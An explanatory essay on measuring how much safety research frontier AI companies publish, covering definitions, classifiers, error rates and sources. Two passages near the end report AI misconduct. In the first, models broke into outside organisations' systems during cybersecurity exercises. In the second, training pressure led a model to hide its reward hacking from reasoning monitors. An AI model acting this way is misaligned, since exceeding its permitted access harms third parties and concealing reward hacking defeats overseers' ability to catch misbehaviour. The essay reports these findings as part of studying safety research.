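# Counting the safety research published by frontier AI companies

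## What paper counts are meant to show

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the usual examples. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) had in mind firms whose models take tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation to train. These companies publish research both on making models more capable and on keeping them from doing harm. A small number of analysts count and sort the papers to find out whether the safety work is keeping pace.

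Safety research is research meant to keep AI systems from causing unintended or serious harm. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of people who publish in the field, defined it as work that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to improve what they can do. A 2024 paper by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic is a clear example. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, and nobody can tell what the model has learned by reading them. Templeton's team found patterns inside a medium-sized model that correspond to concepts, including unsafe code, bias, deception and power-seeking. When they strengthened or weakened some of these patterns, the model's behaviour changed. Better tools of this sort might let developers check a model for dangerous tendencies before release, though Delaney and colleagues point out that Templeton's team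 claimed only that this use was plausible.

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the example of scaling laws, which several of the company's later founders worked out in 2019 while at OpenAI. They found that a model's performance improves predictably as developers enlarge it and train it on more data. Their paper let developers estimate in advance how much a bigger model would improve, and the same team went on to lead the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. Plenty of other work is harder to classify as safety or capabilities research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model toward the preferred ones, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots far more useful to customers. Anthropic noted in 2023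 that safety researchers often argued over whether it "really" was safety research.

Bibliometrics measures research by counting publications, authors and citations. An analyst searches a database of papers, keeps those on the topic, and tallies them by year, country or institution. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) did an early study of this kind on the safety field. They searched three large academic indexes (Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar) for topics such as value alignment and interpretability, and adjusted their search phrases until about 90 percent of a sample of the results were on topic. Their count of papers from 1985 to 2019 rose markedly after 2015. They warned that they had not read all the papers, and that growth in the number of outlets could distort the trend.

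### Why analysts count company papers

The interest in companies comes from a worry that competition may lead them to take chips from safety research. Safety research, capabilities research and paying customers all need the same chips, and Gan (2026) builds an economic model of this conflict in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the theory behind the worry. Armstrong and colleagues (2016) showed how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be careful, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) showed that having more rivals in an industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some experimental support. People in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling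 behind pushed them toward unsafe development.

Theory and laboratory games don't settle how any actual company behaves, and companies also have incentives to do safety research. Delaney and colleagues list three: a good safety record attracts staff and customers, regulators may demand safety work, and some of that work makes products better. Competition could therefore shift safety research toward work that also sells, without changing the amount. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) links commercial competition to research teams moving closer to product teams and to companies increasingly keeping findings internal.

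The most direct way to find out how much a company invests in safety research would be to look at its budgets, staff lists and computing logs, but outsiders rarely can. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment over four years. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, asked large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Checking either proportion requires knowing which computation or spending served safety, and Gan notes that monitors can see how much computing power a company uses far more easily than they can tell safety research from capabilities research. Gan reports from one frontier company's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than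 serving paying customers, but that figure combines both kinds of research.

Even professional graders rely on what companies choose to release. Seven outside reviewers graded AI companies on 37 indicators for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They worked largely from public policies, research and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts, and that the most capable systems are also the least transparent.

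Papers are useful to count because they carry dates, names and affiliations, and anyone can repeat the count. The counts can also be used to test what companies say about themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by Semafor that safety would at some point be "mostly what we think about" at the company. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, set out to compare common intuitions about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with what the three had published.

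### Three questions

Readers of these counts often treat three questions as one: whether safety research is growing, whether it is growing faster than other AI research, and whether the frontier companies are devoting a larger part of their own effort to it. The invented figures below show how the answers can differ.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, worldwide | 1,000 | 3,000 |
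| All AI papers, worldwide | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Safety share, worldwide | 2% | 2% |
| Safety papers from one company | 20 | 30 |
| Other papers from that company | 80 | 30 |
| Safety share of the company's papers | 20% | 50% |
| Projects the company kept to itself | none | unknown |

Safety research is growing, since the number of papers tripled, but no faster than the rest of AI research, which also tripled. Safety rose from a fifth of the company's published papers to half, but by year 5 the company no longer published everything. If it released all its safety work and held back 240 capabilities projects, safety made up 30 of its 300 projects, or 10 percent, half the level of year 1. If it instead held back 60 safety projects and nothing else, safety made up 90 of 120 projects, or 75 percent. An outsider sees the same 60 papers in both cases, so they can't tell whether the share of the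 company's effort going to safety rose or fell.

The first supposition has some basis in practice. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish its capabilities work, because it does not want to speed up capabilities progress. A company with that policy will have a high share of safety papers however its researchers divide their time. Even if a company published everything, paper counts would not measure the salaries, time and chips it spent on safety. A paper that took two people a month counts the same as one that occupied a large team and thousands of processors for a year.

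Careful writers also sometimes treat paper counts as evidence about resources. Bengio and colleagues argue that humanity puts far more resources into making AI powerful than into making it safe, and support this with an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are on safety. The estimate covers papers from all kinds of institutions worldwide, so it is only loose evidence about resources and almost no evidence about particular companies' budgets. *The state of global AI safety research*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, put safety at about 2 percent of AI research. Semafor drew a similar inference when it reported that this figure raised questions about public and private priorities, though it conceded that companies would say safety is built into their work, and that not all safety research ends up in a public paper.

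### From finished work to a counted paper

Four steps separate the work a company does from the number in a study. The company decides what to publish. An analyst then has to find the papers, sort the safety papers from the others, and decide who gets credit when the authors come from several organisations. Before the last step, the count for one company in one year is

counted safety papers = (W × p × f × r) + (N × e)

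Here W is the number of safety projects the company finished, and p is its publication rate. f is the fraction of its safety papers that the analyst's search finds, and r is recall, the fraction of those that the analyst or a classifier (a program that sorts papers by their titles, abstracts or text) correctly labels as safety. N is the number of non-safety papers in the collection, and e is the false positive rate, the fraction of them wrongly labelled as safety.

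A company might finish 100 safety projects and publish 60. The search finds 48 of these, and the classifier correctly labels 36 of them as safety research. It also mislabels 10 of the 200 other papers in the collection as safety research, which brings the count to 46. Universities led 16 of the 46, so if the analyst credits only papers that the company led, the study reports 30.

Even when some work goes uncounted, doubling the work roughly doubles the count, as long as p, f and r stay fixed and false positives are few. The count can mislead when one of these rates changes. If the company doubles its safety work to 200 projects while its publication rate falls from 60 to 30 percent, it still publishes 60 papers, and its safety work appears not to have grown. Losses distort the safety share only when they remove different proportions of safety papers and other papers, as happened in the invented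 company above.

Some safety research is never published. Juric and colleagues mention the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety nonprofit that decided for security reasons to keep most of its work private. Delaney and colleagues add two other reasons, commercial secrecy and reluctance to write up a paper. Counts also depend on which work is found and included. Riedel and Deibel built a database of research on the safety of transformative AI and found that technical papers from safety-focused organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. When they included blog posts, the total rose from 125 to 161. They could not explain the drop in papers and advised against strong conclusions, partly because recent papers take time to surface and partly because a blog post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper.

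How papers are sorted can change the result even more. *Brainrot* (2026) put AI safety at about 12 percent of the papers at several leading conferences in 2025, roughly six times the Georgetown estimate. The two figures are based on different years, collections of papers and definitions of safety, so the gap doesn't show that safety's share grew. The result also depends on how credit is assigned. If a paper has one author at OpenAI and nine at universities, OpenAI gets credit for a whole paper in an any-affiliation count, a tenth of a paper in a fractional count, and nothing in a lead-organisation count unless it led the work.

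### The first counts

Riedel and Deibel's database, which covered 2016 to 2020 most fully, already attributed papers to 17 organisations, including DeepMind and OpenAI. It was meant mainly to help donors judge safety organisations, and Riedel and Deibel called the drawbacks of counting papers "massive". The estimates that Bengio and colleagues cite come from separate work at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which began with Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022). Toner and Acharya used a CSET map that groups scientific papers into clusters based on citations between them. They searched for keywords on three topics (robustness, interpretability, and reward learning, in which a system infers its goal from people) and found 42 clusters where at least 5 percent of the papers contained a keyword and at least half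 were about AI. They read titles to cut the list to 13, then sampled papers from each and dropped clusters where fewer than 40 percent looked relevant. The eight remaining clusters held 15,197 papers, compared with over 1.9 million in all clusters made up mostly of AI papers, so safety was perhaps less than 1 percent of AI research.

Toner and Acharya presented this as a first exploration, and their number should be read as one. Their clusters included papers unrelated to safety, especially in reward learning, where much of the work came from robotics. They also expected that many relevant papers were in clusters they had left out. They charted growth by country and region rather than by company.

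In 2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of CSET, again covered the whole field but replaced the clusters with a classifier that judged articles one by one. The same year, Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by topic. They did not count the companies' other papers, so their study shows what kinds of safety work the three publish but not what share of their papers is about safety. The two teams also defined safety differently. ETO's deliberately broad definition includes work on biased algorithms and unreliable image recognition, while Delaney and colleagues included only technical work on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse.

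## Deciding which papers count as safety research

ETO could define safety research so differently from Delaney and colleagues because the field has no agreed boundary. ETO notes that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the leading research repositories. Each team therefore writes its own definition and applies it to a set of papers by hand or with a program.

### Four definitions

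ETO counts research focused on making AI systems work as intended, with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. This includes work on robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs), explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human intentions, and the testing and monitoring of systems in use. Safety has to be the main subject, so ETO doesn't count a paper about something else just because it includes a short impact assessment or improves general accuracy, even though a more accurate system may well be safer. ETO also leaves out most work on privacy, abstract arguments about what fairness means, and research agendas. It usually excludes public policy papers too, because it sees them as shaping other people's incentives rather than making systems safer directly.

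Delaney and colleagues study a narrower subject, technical work against large-scale accidents and misuse, which they call "safe AI development". They exclude three related kinds of work that they still consider potentially valuable: fixing systems that companies have already released, building technical tools for governance (such as protection against model theft), and making the wider world more resilient (for instance, by using AI to strengthen cyber defences).

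Strauss and colleagues chose the term "safety and reliability" to include what happens after release. Their definition covers technical and policy research over a model's whole life, and their eight categories include ethics and bias, privacy and security, and governance. But they looked only at generative AI. They treated all of Anthropic and OpenAI's published research as generative AI research, leaving out system cards and product promotions. For papers from OpenAlex, an open research database, the title or abstract had to contain a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" (the design behind most current language models).

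*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, uses the narrowest definition. It presents a tracker that sorts every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) into one of four classes. Only "frontier & misalignment" counts as safety, where misalignment means a system's tendency to act in ways its developers did not intend. The other three classes are general capabilities, ethics and fairness, and a class that combines truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI.

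Five invented papers show how much the definitions differ. The first tests whether a language model that screens job applications favours one race. The second defends an image classifier against pictures altered to fool it. The third trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, the fourth looks for the internal patterns a language model uses when it deceives, and the fifth proposes licences for developers of powerful language models.

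| | ETO's broad definition | "Safe AI development" | "Safety and reliability" | "Frontier & misalignment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness audit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Adversarial-image defence | Yes | Borderline | Only if it mentions a transformer or generative model, or if Anthropic or OpenAI published it | Borderline |
| Human-feedback training | Usually | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Interpretability paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
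| Policy proposal | Usually not | No | Yes | Probably |

The image defence is hard to classify. Delaney and colleagues have a category for robustness, but they also require papers to be relevant to large-scale risks, and a defence tested on photographs of animals may not be. The tracker lists adversarial robustness among its 17 safety topics but puts ordinary reliability in another class. It includes only 105 safety papers in total from 2020 to 2022, so it can't include many image defences from those years.

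The human-feedback paper could fail two of the tests because of how it describes its method. ETO includes alignment with human intentions but is less likely to accept a paper whose main evidence of value is higher scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. The tracker has a topic for alignment training, but the same method could fall under general capabilities if the abstract discusses only better performance.

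Even the interpretability paper passes all four partly because of its subject. If it had explained why a medical program flagged a particular scan, ETO would still have counted it, but the tracker would probably have classed it as explainable AI and not as safety.

The narrower definitions also don't fit entirely inside the broader ones. ETO's definition is broad but usually excludes policy proposals, while the tracker's narrow class includes a topic for policy and governance. An analyst therefore can't subtract a narrow count from a broad one to find how many papers only the broad definition covers.

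A written definition still leaves room for judgement. In a comment on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, the post about Riedel and Deibel's collection, one of the curators called papers by Dan Hendrycks "very borderline" under the collection's criteria. Hendrycks later co-wrote one of the research agendas from which Delaney and colleagues drew their categories.

### How ETO built its classifier

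ETO had far too many articles to read, so it trained a program to imitate people applying its definition. ETO's *Documentation* describes the procedure.

CSET staff first picked 2,806 articles from AI research in general and from conferences, workshops and repositories relevant to safety. They read each title and abstract and marked the article as safety research or not. To check how stable the definition was, other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of the articles, and they agreed with the first marks 75 percent of the time. This agreement is modest, because if three in ten of the articles were safety papers, two people marking at random in that proportion would already agree on 58 percent of them.

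The team then added 15,000 unmarked AI articles and split the whole set into 15 percent for developing rules, 70 percent for training, and 15 percent for validation, the final test.

ETO then used 83 labelling functions, simple rules that each vote on whether a paper is about safety. For example, a rule might vote yes whenever an abstract contains the phrase "adversarial example". Of the 83 rules, 69 looked for words, text patterns or dates, and 14 checked whether a paper belonged to a group of papers with similar wording. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74 percent on the development set. Precision is the fraction of papers labelled as safety that are about safety. Together, the rules voted on 99 percent of the development papers, with about five votes per paper, and conflicted on roughly a tenth of the papers.

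Software combined the votes into a label for each article, called "weak" because it rests on imperfect rules instead of a person's reading. The team trained a form of logistic regression on these weak labels. This let them use thousands of articles that nobody had read, but the classifier also learned some of the rules' mistakes. On the validation set, it had a precision of 73.1 percent, so about one in four of the papers it labelled as safety were something else, and a recall of 79.8 percent, so it found about four in five of the safety papers. ETO then ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

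Some of the rules used the year of publication, which ETO thought would help separate safety papers from unrelated ones. A rule that favours recent papers because safety research has become more common may sort individual papers better, but it could also exaggerate the growth in safety research that the count is supposed to measure.

### Prompting a language model instead

A newer method avoids most of this labour by giving a language model the definition and each paper's title and abstract, then asking it for a category. CSET tested this on subjects other than safety in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024), using two prompts with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The first asked for a one-sentence summary of the paper. The second asked whether the summary described the development of large language models, the design and manufacture of chips, or neither.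 Precision was 88 percent and recall 100 percent for language models, compared with 86 and 73 percent for chips. The researchers needed far fewer labelled papers than they would have needed to train a classifier, because they used the labels only to refine the prompts and check the results.

These scores are better in most respects than those of ETO's safety classifier, but the comparison isn't fair. A paper about building language models nearly always mentions them in its abstract, while whether a paper is about safety often depends on emphasis, and CSET's own researchers disagreed about that a quarter of the time. ETO uses prompting to identify papers on language models and chips, but still uses its trained classifier for safety.

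The conference tracker, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, does use prompting to identify safety papers. DeepSeek V4 Flash read every title and abstract, and the authors revised the prompt until the results fitted their criteria. The paper reports no precision or recall, but it links to the full rubric and to the model's reasoning for each safety paper, so readers can check individual decisions. The authors concede that safety has a fuzzy boundary with truthfulness, explainable AI and fairness.

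Strauss and colleagues started with 9,439 generative AI papers and kept those whose title or abstract contained at least one word from a long list, including "control", "evaluation" and "testing" as well as "alignment" and "bias". About half passed. They then prompted an OpenAI model to judge whether each remaining paper was really about safety and reliability, which left 1,178. The second step was needed because "evaluation" appears in papers on nearly every topic in machine learning. The method still misses any safety paper whose title and abstract contain none of the listed words.

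Some direct evidence shows how well a prompted model agrees with experts, though on a harder task. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had GPT-6 Luna score papers on AI safety and AI ethics for how seriously each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. The researchers also scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had initially placed in unusual categories. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing, so the later figures are a less independent comparison.

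Every method that relies on titles and abstracts depends on how authors present their work. If safety becomes a more attractive label, authors may mention it more often without changing their research. Neither a trained classifier nor a prompted model can easily detect this.

### How labelling errors change the measured share

Suppose 2 percent of a large collection of AI papers are safety research, and that a classifier finds 80 percent of them while wrongly labelling 1 percent of the other papers. The safety share it reports is

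measured share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

which gives 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98, or about 2.6 percent. In a collection of 10,000 papers, the classifier correctly labels 160 of the 200 safety papers and wrongly labels 98 of the 9,800 others. About 38 percent of the papers in the safety count are therefore false positives, even though the classifier makes a mistake on only one ordinary paper in a hundred. Ordinary papers are so numerous that a small error rate produces a lot of errors.

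The same classifier behaves quite differently where safety research is common:

| True safety share | Safety papers found, per 10,000 | Other papers wrongly labelled | Measured share | False positives in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | 98 | 2.6% | 38% |
| 6% | 480 | 94 | 5.7% | 16% |
| 40% | 3,200 | 60 | 32.6% | 2% |

With these error rates, the classifier overstates any true share below about 5 percent and understates any share above it. If safety's share of the field tripled from 2 to 6 percent, the measured share would only slightly more than double, because false positives inflate the starting figure. At a company where safety makes up 40 percent of the papers, the measured share would be 33 percent, mainly because the classifier misses some safety papers. Comparing a safety-heavy company with the field as a whole would therefore understate the gap.

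ETO's published scores give some idea of the errors in its count. Besides precision and recall, ETO reports an F1 score, which combines the two. The F1 score is 76.3 percent for safety papers alone and averages 82.5 percent across the safety and non-safety categories. Together, the scores imply that about three in ten of the validation articles were safety papers, and that the classifier wrongly labelled about 13 percent of the others as safety research.

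That rate can't hold for AI research in general. If the classifier mislabelled 13 percent of ordinary papers, ETO would have found a safety share of at least 13 percent, and it found about 2. The likely explanation is that many of the articles the staff marked by hand came from places that publish safety work, so even the ones they rejected resembled safety papers. Across the whole database the false positive rate must be 2 percent or less, but within that range it makes a large difference. Turning the formula around gives

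true share = (measured share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

If the model has a recall of 80 percent and no false positives, a measured share of 2 percent means a true share of 2.5 percent. With the same recall and a false positive rate of 1 percent, the true share is about 1.3 percent, and roughly half the papers counted aren't safety research. The precision of 73.1 percent on the validation set can't be used to choose between these estimates, because precision falls as safety papers become rarer, and they are far rarer in the database. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* rightly warns that the model produces some false positives and that readers should treat its counts as estimates.

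The conference tracker's error rate has a tighter limit, at least in its early years. It labelled 9 of the 2,701 papers accepted in 2019 as safety research, so it wrongly applied that label to at most about 0.3 percent of the papers that weren't. This limit may not hold for recent years, when many more papers concern language models and are close to the boundary of what counts as safety research.

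### Research that makes models both safer and more capable

Even a perfect classifier would need a rule for whether training on human feedback counts as safety research. Delaney and colleagues accept that safety and capabilities research have no clear boundary and that some work is both. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best. The largest category, "enhancing human feedback", contains 31 of their 80 papers. It includes both methods that already make commercial chatbots more helpful and speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge. Debate is meant for future systems whose work people can't check unaided, and companies have less commercial reason to pursue it. Excluding the whole category would reduce the count from 80 to 49, while excluding only the methods already used in commercial products would give a number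 between the two.

Strauss and colleagues define safety research broadly. Their alignment category includes making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", and their testing category includes performance benchmarks that assess what models can do. Some of that work could equally count as capabilities research. They also cite research by Sharma and colleagues showing that people sometimes prefer a persuasive answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Training on such preferences can teach a model to flatter its users, so the method in a paper on human feedback might make a model more useful but less honest.

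In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace these arguments with a measurement. The title refers to their worry that developers could present ordinary progress as safety progress. If bigger models automatically score better on a safety benchmark, a company can raise its score just by building a bigger model.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the combination of scores along which the models differ most, to give each model a single capabilities score. This score captured about 71 percent of the variation in the benchmark scores. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how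 closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100 percent means an identical order, 0 means no relation, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe on that measure.

Two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capabilities. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, in which language models grade conversations, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Their correlations with the amount of computation used in training were almost the same. These figures are comparable to the average correlation among general-ability benchmarks, 67.5 percent, and well above the 40 percent below which Ren and colleagues called a correlation low. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study on the Alignment Forum, reports that around half of safety benchmarks had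 a high correlation with capabilities.

Ren and colleagues proposed to define safety research as a set of goals that are measurably distinct from general progress in capabilities. They argued that reasoning alone couldn't separate the two, and gave the arguments for and against alignment research to show why. Supporters distinguish how capable a system is from how well people can direct it, and warn that a powerful system could pursue the wrong goal. Critics answer that people prefer smarter assistants, so training a model to satisfy preferences largely means making it smarter. Both arguments sound reasonable, but an analyst can't use either to decide whether a particular paper counts as safety research.

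The measurement has limits. The models ranged from a tiny version of Qwen-1.5 to the far larger Mixtral 8x22B, and across such a range almost anything that improves with size will correlate strongly with ability. Two models of equal ability could still differ a good deal in how well they follow their users' intentions. The results also depend on which models and ability benchmarks go into the calculation. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may not hold for today's much more capable systems. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good.

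The test is also hard to use for counting papers because it applies to benchmarks, and many safety papers don't use one. A high correlation on Chatbot Arena is a good reason to doubt a company that cites its Arena score as proof of safety. It is a much weaker reason to exclude a paper on how people might supervise a system more capable than they are, because Chatbot Arena doesn't measure that.

Later counts have not adopted the test and still sort papers by topic, whereas Ren and colleagues wanted to sort them by effect. Strauss and colleagues kept alignment as a category in 2025, and alignment training is the second-largest safety topic in the 2026 conference tracker, with 457 papers. A sensible topic-based count would report its total with and without the dual-purpose categories, so that readers can see whether a trend depends on them.

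### What a narrow definition leaves out

The other disputed boundary is between AI safety and AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers, gathered up to July 2025. The ethics papers were the complete proceedings of two conferences, one on AI, ethics and society and the other on fairness, accountability and transparency. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they took the safety papers from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers.

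Some subjects appeared almost entirely in the ethics papers: racial disparities, facial recognition, algorithmic management of workers, data collection without consent, and people's inability to appeal automated decisions. A count restricted to misalignment and frontier risks would miss nearly all of this work. The safety papers contained nearly all the work on other subjects, such as catastrophic risk, hidden backdoors in models, and collusion between AI systems, and most of the work that traces a model's reasoning through its internal parts.

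But the fields also work on many of the same problems. Both study how to explain a model's decisions, how to learn what people value, how to stop malicious use, and how systems behave on data unlike their training data. Papers on jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, now appear at the ethics conferences too. An analyst who collected papers only from safety laboratories would miss those because of where they appeared rather than what they were about.

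Safety and ethics researchers seldom discuss each other's positions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged from the other field, and found that 75 percent of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to it. This makes the two fields look more separate than they are. Two papers may address the same problem in different terms, and a keyword list or prompt that uses one field's terms can easily miss the paper written in the other's.

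A narrow definition can also make a change of subject look like growth. For example, a company might publish 20 fairness papers and 10 misalignment papers in one year, then 5 and 25 a few years later. Its safety output grew by 150 percent if only the misalignment papers count, but stayed at 30 papers if the fairness papers count too. Something like this may be happening, since Strauss and colleagues found that the leading companies' attention to bias had waned while their work on alignment and testing increased.

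## Collecting the companies' publications

A classifier can sort only the papers that somebody has collected. Academic AI research is fairly easy to collect because most of it appears in a few archives and conferences. But frontier AI companies also publish on their own websites, on team blogs and in the reports that accompany new models, and no single source covers all of these.

| Source | What it offers | What it misses |
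|---|---|---|
| arXiv, a server for papers that may not yet have passed peer review | Dated full papers, free to search | Work that appears only on a website |
| Scholarly databases | Citations and affiliations | Website-only work, and some abstracts |
| Conference proceedings | A final list for each year | Work that authors never submit or reviewers reject |
| Company research pages | Work the company chose to present | Staff papers the company doesn't link to |
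| Alignment blogs | Early and informal results | Work by other teams, and posts on outside forums |
| System cards | Tests of particular models | Research unconnected to a release |

### Where the companies publish

Even on arXiv, an analyst has to pick out the safety papers, for example by searching for keywords or following citations. The LessWrong post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a citation search. Its author started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's model Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classified as safety papers. This method finds papers whose titles don't reveal their subject, but it favours those connected to the first 350, and the author warns that it underrepresents blog posts and anything not on arXiv. After a reader mentioned Transformer Circuits, where Anthropic's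 interpretability team publishes, the author found that the search had missed two papers from the site.

Scholarly databases have a similar gap. Strauss and colleagues found that OpenAlex includes most arXiv papers but omits those on company websites, and it held none from Anthropic. They therefore collected papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites themselves. They did not do this for Meta, and warn that their sample probably understates the impact of corporate research as a result. They filled in missing abstracts from other services, but 92 papers still had none, so they could classify those only by title.

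Proceedings are the easiest source to recheck because the list of accepted papers doesn't change. *Whose Safety?* (2026) drew 69,344 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and excluded only 54, for lack of a usable abstract. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three that the conference tracker covers, supplied 59 percent of those papers. A count limited to these three would miss work at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and everything a company never submits to a conference.

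The companies publish their informal research in different places. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* carries notes and early findings that the team doesn't think "warrant a full publication", alongside entries for full papers. OpenAI opened a similar blog in December 2025. Its first post, *Hello World*, describes it as a place for work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published". Google DeepMind's researchers mostly post informal results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, as one of them explained in the comments on *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*.

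A new outlet can make a company appear to be doing more research. The OpenAI researcher who announced the blog had found more safety research inside the company than expected, but much of it was too short or informal for the main company blog. Counting posts would show an increase from December 2025 even if OpenAI did no more research than before. Anthropic lists 11 entries on its blog for 2024 and 37 for 2025, and some of that rise may also come from a lower standard for publishing. Excluding blogs avoids this problem but omits the research published on them.

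Blogs also contain posts that aren't clearly research, and an analyst who counts every post gives these the same weight as research. For example, OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* has featured both LASER, a technique for finding the data most useful in testing a model's safety, and an essay in which Jakub Pachocki calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

### Findings that appeared outside papers

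Some of the most detailed safety findings of 2026 came out as company reports. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and announced in a news post that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that added a fourth incident. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

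The September report contains much of what a research paper would. Anthropic's researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the recorded run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet did little to change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers then built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The report also describes these methods and their limitations.

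Google published another such result, on reward hacking, inside a long document about a product, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Reward hacking is when a model exploits flaws in its grading instead of doing the task properly. Cheng (2026) quoted the passage on LessWrong, in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google's researchers examined a small training run that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. During training, signs of reward hacking rose by 26 percent, while words associated with it fell by 61 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout. This matters for safety because developers read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and this kind of training can hide the misbehaviour without stopping it.

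A count restricted to papers would miss all of this work. If reports are included, an analyst has to decide what counts as one item, since a single system card may describe dozens of tests. Anthropic notes, for example, that its earlier system cards described milder forms of the recklessness and biased reasoning in the four incidents. An analyst could count each finding separately, but findings inside a report have no abstracts or author lists of their own, and most classifiers need at least an abstract. The problem may grow, because Anthropic is setting up a regular process for publishing findings about its models' behaviour in addition to its system cards.

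### A search across three companies

Delaney and colleagues collected publications from company websites and arXiv for their September 2024 study. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They chose Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI because these were arguably the leading developers of advanced AI. They then read research agendas and surveys of the field, consulted experts, and settled on 11 categories of work.

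The count included papers that came out between January 2022 and July 2024, were relevant to safe AI development, and had a strong connection to one of the companies. A paper had a strong connection if it appeared on the company's website or its first author listed the company as an affiliation. Papers from Google Brain, another AI group within Google, counted only after it merged with DeepMind in April 2023.

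The researchers went through posts on the three websites by hand. They wrote a program to search arXiv for papers with a safety-related term in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They read the title and abstract of each result, and more of the paper if they were unsure. They gave each paper a single category, then checked their choices with a language model.

| Category | Aim of the work | First version | Corrected |
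|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's preferences, even where people struggle to judge the output | 21 | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Turn a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand | 17 | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 8 | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 7 | 9 |
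| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power or resources | 3 | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report what they believe | 2 | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build AI in new ways that are safer from the start | 2 | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 0 | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models with dangerous traits in order to study them | 1 | 1 |
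| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0 |
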